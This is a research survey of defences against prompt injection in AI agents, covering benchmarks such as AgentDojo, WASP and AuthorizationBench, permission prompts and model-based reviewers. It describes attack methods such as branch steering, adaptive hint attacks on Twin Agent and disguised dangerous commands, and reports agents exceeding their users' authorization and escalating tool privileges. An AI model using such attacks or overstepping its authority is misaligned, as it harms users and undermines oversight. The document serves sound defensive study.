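Whether hiding text makes an agent less useful depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would complete it whatever the agent finds. In symbols, let D be the set of states the user's mailbox and other data might be in, and let T(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task in state d. The task is data-independent if some sequence belongs to T(d) for every d in D:

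⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

A task is data-dependent if the agent has to learn something from the data to know what to do. Otherwise, it is data-independent. Variables make more tasks data-independent than it might seem. For example, "Summarise my latest three emails and send the summary to Priya" is data-independent, because the planner can refer to the summary by name and take the same steps whatever it contains.

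The email assistant has tasks of both kinds:

| Request | What has to come from untrusted text | How the assistant can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the latest emails and send the summary to Priya | Only the content of the message | Follow a fixed plan with the emails hidden |
| Pay this invoice | The amount and perhaps the account number | Follow a fixed plan, with a separate check on the payment details |
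| Add a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one | Whether to act, and the details | Get a yes or no, then pass on the details in a variable |
| Do whatever my emails ask | Which actions to take | Open the emails and lose later actions, or ask the user to endorse them |

In principle, the assistant can summarise the emails for Priya just as well when they are hidden from the planner, because reading them wouldn't change the plan. Real models sometimes mishandle variables, which lowers their benchmark scores, but better planning can reduce these losses without weakening the policy.

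The request to do whatever the emails ask is different, because the assistant's instructions then come from text an attacker can write. The task fails if the planner can't read that text, but a stranger can direct the assistant if the planner reads it and can still act freely. Better planning doesn't remove this conflict, so the user has to give up some of the work, accept some of the risk, or spend time checking the emails. The conflict is milder for meeting requests when the planner gets only the answer to a yes-or-no question, because so little information gives an attacker little influence.

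The steps for paying an invoice are fixed, so an attacker can't make the assistant do anything except pay. But if the account number comes from the invoice, the attacker can choose who gets the money. Taking the number from a list of known suppliers prevents this, but somebody has to verify the account number of any new supplier. Data-independence therefore removes the conflict over which actions to take, but not always the conflict over their details, such as the account number.

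An agent can also safely do a data-dependent task if the data it depends on is trusted. One test of FIDES asked an agent to change the user's bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transactions' amounts and dates were trusted, but their subject lines were not. The agent noticed an unusually large amount and changed the password without reading any of the subject lines.

Developers can also handle some data-dependent tasks by planning for every likely situation in advance. Foerster and colleagues did this for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Much of what these agents encounter is predictable, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open, so the planner can write a program with a branch for each possibility before seeing the screen. A quarantined model then identifies which branch applies. These plans averaged about 40 branches,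 compared with about 4 for the simpler tasks in AgentDojo.

An attacker can't add a branch to the agent's plan but may be able to choose which one the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner, the quarantined model identifies it as one, and the agent clicks on it and arrives at a malicious site. The agent is still following its plan, which allows for clicking on banners. Planning ahead also fails when the steps appear only in the untrusted text, as in an email full of to-do items.

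How often people need data-dependent work is less clear. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the choice and order of an email assistant's actions should rarely depend on untrusted data, so fixed plans would suit most requests. Costa and colleagues classed 5% of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office as data-dependent, but about 43% in its messaging workspace and 44% in its bank, where many tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more changeable tasks, uses a narrower test, whether the agent must revise its plan along the way, and counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as meeting it.

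*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much the user leaves open. Some specify the action and its details, some specify the action but have the agent read the details from a document, and some let the document determine the action too. Attacks succeeded much more often on requests that left the action open. Ma and colleagues add that people typically leave something unspecified, since they use agents to avoid spelling everything out.

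An agent that ignored all instructions in third-party material would protect such users, but *AgentDyn* points out that most of the instructions an agent finds there are harmless and many are necessary. For example, an agent could not buy anything if it ignored the instruction to log in on a checkout page.

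## How much usefulness do security restrictions cost on benchmarks?

Researchers have tried to measure how much restrictions like these reduce an agent's usefulness, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. In early measurements, strict defences seemed to reduce usefulness a lot. Later measurements suggest that part of this loss came from an unfair comparison, and that better designs and better models can remove much of the rest.

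### How AgentDojo and WASP work

AgentDojo contains 97 tasks set in a simulated office, bank, messaging workspace and travel service. Each task consists of a user's request, a set of tools and a starting state, such as the contents of a mailbox. Researchers test security by adding prompt injections to what the agent will read. A program then checks whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

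WASP tests web-browsing agents on simulated versions of the discussion site Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab. Kolluri and colleagues explain that the user asks the agent either to comment on a post or to upvote it. An attacker plants text to divert the agent towards one of 21 goals, either by stating the goal directly or by telling the agent to click a link whose address contains it. Combining the requests, goals and delivery methods gives 84 tests.

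Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, and attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Researchers sometimes count more strictly. On WASP, for example, Kolluri and colleagues count an attack as successful even if it only distracts the agent from the user's request. Neither number means much alone, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but also a utility of zero.

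Many defences have an adjustable setting, such as how much untrusted text reaches the part of the agent that acts. Loosening the setting usually raises both utility and attack success, so plotting one against the other shows the tradeoff as a curve. One design is clearly better than another if it does better on one measure and no worse on the other. Otherwise the choice depends on how much harm an attack would do. A 1% attack success rate might be acceptable for an agent that sorts photographs but not for one that makes payments.

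### The 30% loss

Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier defences based on information-flow control, including FIDES, cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that this figure compares an agent that gets no human help with one that gets unlimited help. The restricted agent failed whenever a policy blocked a necessary action. The unrestricted agent took every action without asking the user, although many commercial agents would have asked first.

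Their alternative measure is TCR@k, the task completion rate with at most k human interventions. An intervention is a request for a person to approve an action or endorse some text:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k interventions) / (all tasks)

TCR@0 measures what the agent can do alone, and TCR@∞ measures what it can do with unlimited help. The team also adds up the interventions across all the tasks an agent completes.

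Suppose two email assistants attempt the same five tasks. One asks for approval before every consequential action, while the other uses labels and asks only when an action would break a policy.

| Request | Interventions, always asks | Interventions, uses labels |
|---|---|---|
| Count today's appointments | 0 | 0 |
| Send the boss today's schedule | 1 | 0 |
| Accept the invitation if the venue is nearby | 1 | 1 |
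| Do the three jobs listed in Priya's email | 3 | 1, to endorse the email |
| Book a restaurant for the team | Task fails | Task fails |
| **TCR@0** | **20%** | **40%** |
| **TCR@1** | **60%** | **80%** |
| **TCR@∞** | **80%** | **80%** |

With the same amount of help, the second assistant, which uses labels, always does at least as well as the first. It also needs two interventions in total instead of five. Comparing its 40% without help to the first assistant's 80% with unlimited help would wrongly suggest that labels halve an assistant's usefulness.

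Kolluri and colleagues ran four agents on AgentDojo using OpenAI's o3-mini model. The basic agent needs approval for every consequential action. A second agent adds labels, FIDES also hides untrusted text in variables, and PRUDENTIA also accounts for the policies when it plans.

| Agent, using o3-mini | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ | Total interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
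| Basic with labels | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |

Adding labels reduced the interventions by a third without changing how many tasks the agent could complete with unlimited help. FIDES scored 50.1% and the basic agent 62.5%, so the older kind of comparison would show a loss of about 12 points for FIDES, but only about 3 for PRUDENTIA.

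But the reply doesn't explain the whole cost. With GPT-4o, an older model, FIDES completed only 56.3% of tasks with unlimited help, compared with 72.2% for the basic agent. More approvals could not close that 16-point gap. PRUDENTIA did better than FIDES with unlimited help but worse without any, at 42.5% against 50.3%. Its extra planning seems to need a model good enough to use it.

With GPT-5, the newest model in the study, the loss disappeared. PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of tasks without help, while the basic agent completed 72.3% with unlimited help. PRUDENTIA needed about 7 interventions in total, compared with 52 for the basic agent. Developers have released several generations of models since o3-mini came out in early 2025, and GPT-5 is no longer new. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 suggests that current models would lose little on these tasks, though three or four models are weak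 evidence of a trend.

Restrictions can also cost money. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA cost four to ten times as much per task as the basic agent with labels, because its instructions are long and it takes extra steps to plan. It still cost less than seven US cents a task, and Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce the cost.

No real users took part in the experiment. The researchers assumed that a person would approve every action a task needed and stop every action caused by an attack. Real users get tired of approving actions, so the basic agent would probably be less safe in practice than in the experiment. An agent that asks for approval 7 times instead of 52 has an advantage that its completion rate doesn't measure.

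### When hiding text helps

Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA on WASP with four models, and no attack succeeded. Attacks on the basic agent succeeded in 15% to 61% of tests, depending on the model and the website. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many of the user's tasks as the basic agent in every case, without any interventions. With o3-mini, both agents completed 72.9% of the GitLab tasks, but PRUDENTIA completed 58.3% of the Reddit tasks and the basic agent 25%.

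The restricted agent did better because the planted text often confused the basic agent, while PRUDENTIA's planner never received it. Hiding text can therefore make an agent more useful when the text is hostile. But every WASP test includes an attack, so these results don't measure how the restriction affects performance on ordinary pages.

The tasks are also ideal for this kind of defence because they are all data-independent. For example, an agent can upvote a post without knowing what it says. A request to upvote the most helpful reply would be harder to protect, because a malicious reply could influence the choice.

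### How much can a short hint carry?

Fixing software is a harder test because an agent often has to see the result of one step before choosing the next. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) divides the work much as the dual-LLM design does. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted text, and a Safe Agent takes privileged actions, such as changing files. At each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a short hint, such as the name of the function that seems to cause a bug. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so the hint only has to supply what is missing. A filter blocks hints that look like planted instructions.

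The researchers tested Twin Agent on 232 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in open-source software. To each report, they added instructions telling the agent to delete a file or write a secret code to a new file. They also ran Twin Agent on AgentDojo, where they compared it with CaMeL, a design that plans before reading anything untrusted.

| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
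|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Two agents, no hints | 0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

Without hints, the pair fixed nothing, because the agent that could change the code could not learn what was wrong with it. Allowing hints of up to 100 characters recovered all the lost usefulness. CaMeL's result may be slightly too low because, to save computing costs, Hu and colleagues let it retry a plan only three times instead of ten. They give its originally reported score as about 35%.

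Twin Agent's average score on AgentDojo was higher than the undefended agent's because it did better in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the messaging workspace, it completed only 66.7% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for the undefended agent. A company that wanted an agent mainly to handle messages would therefore lose about a quarter of the completed tasks.

The team varied the maximum length of a hint in the bug-fixing test from 50 to 200 characters, and also ran it with no limit. With longer hints, the agent fixed more bugs, but attackers also succeeded more often. The measured tradeoff is approximate because the team tested utility on only 20 bugs, so each bug changes the result by five percentage points. At limits of 50 and 100 characters, the pair cost about twice as much to run as an ordinary agent.

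The zero in the table comes from fixed attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Hu and colleagues also built an attack specifically for Twin Agent. They had a model write and revise malicious hints over 100 rounds, then planted instructions in the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to copy those hints word for word, which it always did. The filter caught most of the hints, but some got through in 57 of the 232 runs. In 11 of those, the Safe Agent did what the attacker wanted, so the attack succeeded in 4.7% of all runs.

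When the researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, the attack never worked again. They conclude that its success was largely a matter of chance. But at the original rate, an attacker who filed a hundred bug reports would still succeed about five times.

Twin Agent has no formal guarantee of security. It relies on the observation that hijacking the best recent models seems to take long instructions, but attackers could find shorter ones that work. The Safe Agent can also receive a 100-character hint at every step, and each hint carries far more information than the five bits Armstrong and O'Rourke used as an illustration for their oracle.

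### Checking actions before they run

Some defences check an agent's actions instead of restricting what it reads. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) adapts the accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. One component proposes an action, another checks it against a written policy, a third carries it out, and a fourth audits the records. Each approval works only once and covers only the exact contents the checker examined, so an agent can't get a harmless script approved and then swap in a different one.

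Jing assumed that the agent was the attacker, or that an attacker had fully hijacked it. The main test used 117 dangerous actions disguised to get past the checks, for example by using an unusual name for a protected file.

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Policy check on the text of each command | 43.6% |
| All four components | 30.8% |
| All four components and a sandbox | 7.7% |

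The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past the four components. It did this by restricting where programs could write, however the agent phrased its command. But when Jing reran many of the attacks on the real sandbox, one deleted a file on another disk volume, where the sandbox didn't restrict deletions.

The full system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate operations, or 11.1%. All six refusals came from the sandbox, which allowed writing in fewer places than the policy did. Making the two agree might be an easy way to recover some of this loss. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 54 operations, and Jing gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.2% to 22.2%.

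For comparison, Jing gave three models the same instruction to seek approval before doing anything dangerous, with no other protection. They refused almost no legitimate operations, but Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks and GPT-6 Astra let through all 59. These figures exaggerate the models' weakness. Jing counted a request for approval as permission to go ahead, assuming a hijacked agent might approve its own request, so a model that asked as instructed would score as badly as one that acted without asking.

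### A more robust model with fewer restrictions

If models almost never obeyed planted instructions, an agent could read freely and lose very little usefulness. Developers have made considerable progress. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When they had 100 attempts and could adapt to the model's responses, they succeeded 5% to 6% of the time.

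Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives results for a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 1,804 attacks. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. With 15 attempts, the chance was 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most other developers' models. Choosing a different model can therefore make an agent much more secure without reducing its authority.

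Even a rate of 0.1% can lead to many hijacked agents, because sending an email to many people costs almost nothing. If the rate held in practice, an attacker who reached a million agents would hijack about a thousand.

The rate also depends on the attacks. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. When Gray Swan later added new attacks and scenarios, the rate for the same model was 4.8%. Attackers who can practise do much better still. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against several kinds of attack, with and without added safeguards that scan what the agent reads or check what it does:

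| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Successful attempts, added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer by its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding, earlier attacking program | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacking program | 56.87% | 12.80% |

Gray Swan trained the stronger attacking program on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test, and gave the program 200 attempts at each. It succeeded at least once in 38 scenarios without safeguards and in 36 with them. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions, because attackers seldom know exactly what they are attacking, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch. But a determined attacker could practise on a copy of a popular product.

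The stronger attacking program succeeded only when the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's filters can pass a request to Opus 4.8 when they flag it as possible hacking, and they did so for about 64% of requests in this test. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may be much more robust than the table suggests, or the filters may have diverted the attacks that were most likely to succeed. Either way, filters meant to stop people from using the model for hacking seem to have left the product more exposed to another kind of misuse.

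A model's robustness can also vary by setting. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Fable 5.1's attack success rate of 0.07% in a similar setting suggests rapid progress, although the tests were not identical.

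### Are stronger models easier to steer?

Better models may not resist attacks better, because they are also better at following instructions, including an attacker's. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* reports an average attack success rate of 84.8% across four models. The attacks were designed to make agents leak data, delete data or disrupt cloud computers, and each included a plausible reason for the request.

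| Model | Decides step by step | Plans first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |

The researchers suggest that highly capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions well. This fits the high rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash when they decided step by step. But those two models did best when they planned first, perhaps because they were better at following their own plans. Four models are too few to establish a general rule either way.

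Anthropic's results are mixed too. Fable 5.1 resisted attacks at least as well as its predecessor, Fable 5, in every setting. But Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, was far more robust than Opus 5 against the stronger coding attack. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, 19.47% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 90.93% against Opus 5. Developers can apparently make a model both more capable and more robust, but a more capable model isn't always more robust.

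Planning first still left attack success rates above 70%, because the plan only guided the agent and no software enforced it.

### From short tasks to real work

Benchmark results for a strict design are better evidence of its security than of its usefulness. PRUDENTIA blocked every attack because software enforced its rules, so it should also block attacks that nobody has tried, provided the labels and policies are right. It might be less useful on other tasks, though, if they fit the rules less well. A robust model with few restrictions can attempt almost any task, so its usefulness is more likely to hold up outside the benchmark than its security, which a cleverer attacker might defeat.

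AgentDojo's tasks are short, and with o3-mini, the basic agent with labels finished them in an average of two to four turns. A restriction that rarely matters in a short task might matter more in a long one. If a system wrongly refused 11.1% of operations, as Jing's did, an agent would finish 0.889¹⁰, or about 31%, of jobs that need ten operations, assuming that refusals are independent and that any refusal ends the job. The real loss would probably be smaller, since an agent that can't save a file in one folder can often use another. Tests of single operations can't measure how often an agent would recover from a refusal.

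The bug-fixing test is closer to real work because its bugs come from real projects and the agent has to investigate them step by step. Twin Agent's success there is good evidence that agents can do such work under strong restrictions. But each job has a clear goal and a definite end, and the only untrusted text is the bug report. A programmer's agent might also read web pages, install other people's code and answer colleagues' messages.

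The same agent under the same restrictions can also score differently depending on the mix of tasks. Suppose a restricted agent completes 80% of data-independent tasks and 40% of data-dependent ones. According to the FIDES paper, only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks are data-dependent, so the agent would complete 78% of them. It would complete about 62% of the banking tasks, of which 44% are data-dependent. If a user only ever asked it to do whatever an email asks, it would complete 40%.

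## Can human approval or the agent's own restraint replace hard limits?

A sandbox or a label policy is a hard limit, because software enforces it whatever the agent tries to do. Hard limits sometimes block useful work, and somebody has to write them in advance. Another approach is to leave the agent's authority in place and have a person or the agent judge each action. For example, an email assistant could keep the power to pay any account, as long as its user approves every payment or the assistant can tell which payments the user wants. Judgement can account for details that nobody thought to put in a rule. How well it protects the user depends on how well people and agents exercise it, and researchers have now measured both.

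### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of these requests. In August, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it gave the figure as 97%.

Users can approve almost every request and still be reviewing them carefully. If only one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. But Claude Code also shows users its plans before it starts work, and they reject 39% of those. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, while they are thinking about what they want, whereas a permission prompt interrupts them in the middle of something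 else for a decision about a single command.

In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, which uses a second model to review actions, blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length.

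The testers also caught very little that auto mode missed. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. Stopping every command that either one blocked would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since they weren't working on their own code and knew they were in a study. A programmer protecting their own company's database would probably do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify the new default. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to these factors, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

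### Why more prompts can mean less oversight

An agent that asks its user to approve more actions will show them more of the dangerous ones, but the user becomes less likely to notice them, so asking less often can prevent more harm. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous commands in a year. If it asks about everything, its user sees all 100 but, at the testers' late-session rate, stops only about 5. If it asks only about the riskiest kinds of command, the user might see 80 of the 100 and, with fewer other prompts to review, stop 17% of them, or about 14.

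Some users turn off the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. By June 2026, almost half of the command-line version's active users had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

Even attentive users may not be able to judge what they are approving. Anthropic could reasonably ask Claude Code's users to approve commands because most of those users are programmers. It decided that the office workers who use Claude Cowork shouldn't have to interpret a line of code that deletes files, so it gave that product a fixed boundary. Expertise isn't always enough. An accountant who sees a request to pay a familiar supplier £480 can't tell from the prompt that a fraudster has changed the account number.

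Hard limits can make human approval work better by leaving people with fewer decisions. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent could work inside the sandbox without asking.

According to Anthropic, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They seem to pay less attention to single steps and more to whether the agent is on track. This suits work that the user can undo, such as editing a draft, but an interruption comes too late once the agent has sent an email.

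Human approval also relies on users noticing that something has gone wrong. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents depart from what their users expect, then asked 73 experienced users about these failures. Participants considered the failures they rated most severe the hardest to notice. Those who had never experienced a failure rated it as less noticeable than those who had did, so people may learn to spot some failures only after suffering them. The study measured users' impressions, not what they actually notice, but it casts doubt on whether watchful users will catch the worst mistakes.

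### Can a second model do the reviewing?

Fatigue doesn't affect auto mode. Its reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into approving something. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, the user has to decide.

In tests that Anthropic reported in March 2026, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It caught about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but went further than its user wanted. That figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 90%.

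In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A second model may be able to review any number of actions without fatigue, but it has to interpret the same vague request as the agent it is checking.

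The results also depend heavily on the test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, built attacks to get past the reviewer. Improvements made during the project cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Tu and Tu cite an outside stress test in which the miss rate was as high as 81% and 36.8% of actions fell outside what the reviewer checks.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

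Automated review is therefore probably better than the approval most people give in practice, but some harmful actions will still get through. If an agent attempts one dangerous action in every 1,000 tasks and its reviewer stops 89% of them, one gets through in about every 9,000 tasks. For an agent that does 100 tasks a day, that is about one every three months. Review makes these failures rarer, but only a limit on the agent's authority caps the damage when one happens. Anthropic still advises users to have a person review high-stakes changes to live systems, though its own experiment suggests this will work only if such reviews are rare enough to get proper attention.

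### How often do agents exceed their instructions?

A reviewer would have less to do if agents stayed within their authorization on their own. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a test of whether they do. The paper expands 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its user's instructions into 286 tasks covering fields such as travel, finance and healthcare.

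Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions the user has not authorized. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. An agent found the right fix but also posted some of the user's sensitive code in a reply on the forum. The software doesn't block such actions, and every task has a legitimate way to finish. The agent can also question a simulated user, who replies only when contacted.

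Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort with three wrapper programs, for a total of 24 configurations. They ran each configuration once on all 286 tasks, for 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the runs, with rates for individual configurations ranging from 10.5% to 26.6%.

These tasks recreate situations in which agents have already gone wrong, so the 19.2% doesn't predict the rate in ordinary work. Lim and Neo found severe overreach to be much rarer when they started from real coding sessions. But no configuration avoided the problem, and being good at the tasks didn't prevent it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 both completed about 95% of the tasks, yet GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorization in 15.4% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 23.7%.

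| Comparison | Runs in which the agent exceeded its authorization |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pressure, or a malicious instruction | 23.5%, or 17.6% |
| Unauthorized action causes no direct harm, or causes some | 20.8%, or 17.9% |
| Low reasoning effort, or high | 19.3%, or 19.1% |
| Agent does not consult the user before finishing, or does | 21.6%, or 14.0% |

The first comparison uses 87 pairs of tasks that differ in what tempts the agent to overstep. Some tasks apply ordinary pressures, such as a vague request, an instruction that no longer applies, or a permitted method that takes more steps than a forbidden one. Agents overstepped more often under these pressures than in response to planted commands. This may be because developers train models to be suspicious of planted commands, while taking an extra step for the user looks like good service. Whatever the reason, a defence that only looks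 for attackers would miss a lot of overreach.

Agents overstepped slightly less often when the unauthorized action would cause direct harm, such as losing money or exposing private information, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If agents aren't much more careful when the stakes are high, their restraint is a poor substitute for a hard limit, such as a cap on spending.

More reasoning made almost no difference overall because its effects on different models cancelled out. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Extra reasoning may help one agent identify the limits of its instructions and help another find more actions to take.

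Agents are also inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. Agents finished the task without overstepping in 75.7% of single runs, but did so in all three runs only 63.6% of the time. Someone who has seen an agent do a job properly once should therefore be cautious about letting it do the same job unsupervised every week.

### Does it help if the agent asks first?

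Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the wrapper program, the reasoning effort and the field of work. But it is only a correlation, because the agents chose whether to ask. They may have asked more often on tasks where the limits were easier to see, or on runs in which they were already being more cautious.

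The timing of the questions is another reason for doubt. In 313 runs, agents both asked a question and took an unauthorized action. In 214 of them, every question came after the first unauthorized action, so asking could not have prevented it. A better test would make agents ask at a particular point in randomly chosen runs and compare those with other runs of the same tasks.

The simulated user also differed from real people in that it refused every unauthorized action an agent proposed and never got tired of answering. If agents asked real people much more often, approval fatigue would probably cancel some of the benefit. An agent therefore has to be good at choosing when to ask.

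*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios in which a model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. They include 48 matched pairs that differ in one main respect, such as whether the action can be undone. Suppose a user tells an agent to clean up the generated files in a downloads folder. Moving an image to the bin, where the user can recover it for 30 days, is reasonable. Deleting it permanently is more drastic, and the agent might do better to ask first.

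All ten models that Pochampally tested asked for permission less often when carrying out a task than when judging an action someone else had proposed. The rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, including that an agent carrying out a task could choose its own action, so the experiment can't show what caused the drop. It is still a reason not to take an agent's sensible answers about permission as proof that it will show restraint.

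Agreement with human judges can be misleading too. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that decided whether to act or ask by looking for certain words, such as ones suggesting risk. The rule agreed with the majority of three human judges more often than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, so the differences that ought to matter mostly had no effect on it.

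The judges also often disagreed with each other, and were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. For instance, they were split over whether an agent needs permission for a step the user didn't request. No agent could satisfy all of them, so a user who wants particular behaviour may have to specify it.

Agents' restraint seems most reliable when somebody has already written down the rule. When Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit written policy, they correctly decided whether to act or ask between 97.3% and 100% of the time. In tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code stopped overreaching when the prompt made clear what the user had agreed to. Software could enforce many written rules directly, such as a ban on permanent deletion. Others, such as a request not to send anything that would embarrass a colleague, need a model to interpret them, and for these the agent's own restraint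 may be the best protection available.

### Can training teach agents to use less authority?

An agent can also show restraint in its choice of tools. To check whether its user is free on Tuesday, for example, it could use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can search the user's entire workspace. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 such choices in the ToolPrivBench benchmark. Each scenario offered three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools, and any of the six could do the job.

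Six of the models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%. Yang and colleagues also made the weaker tools fail temporarily, with errors unrelated to privileges, such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after a single weaker tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. An agent that starts out restrained can therefore become less so when its tools fail, as they often do in real computer systems.

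Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from choosing excessive privileges. Yang and colleagues trained two small models this way, and both became much less likely to help with harmful tasks. One then chose excessive privileges slightly less often, but the other chose them more often. Refusing harmful requests and using the weakest adequate tool for legitimate ones appear to be separate behaviors.

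Training aimed at the second habit is more promising. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for completing tasks with the weaker tools and penalised them for moving to stronger ones too soon. Tu and Tu penalised only the use of authority the task didn't require, so an agent that has to change a file loses no reward for doing so. Because completing the task earns most of the reward, the agent can't score well by doing nothing.

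| Model | What the training taught | Excessive privileges on ToolPrivBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | To refuse harmful requests | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | To refuse harmful requests | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | To prefer weaker tools | 64.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | To avoid excess authority | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | The same, plus 400 more tasks, half of them in ToolPrivBench's style | 45.2% | 38.1% |

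Yang and colleagues got the largest improvement, and their training barely affected the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use. This is good evidence that a model can learn to use less authority without becoming less competent. But they trained it on scenarios built similarly to those in the test, and even then it chose excessive privileges in more than a quarter of cases.

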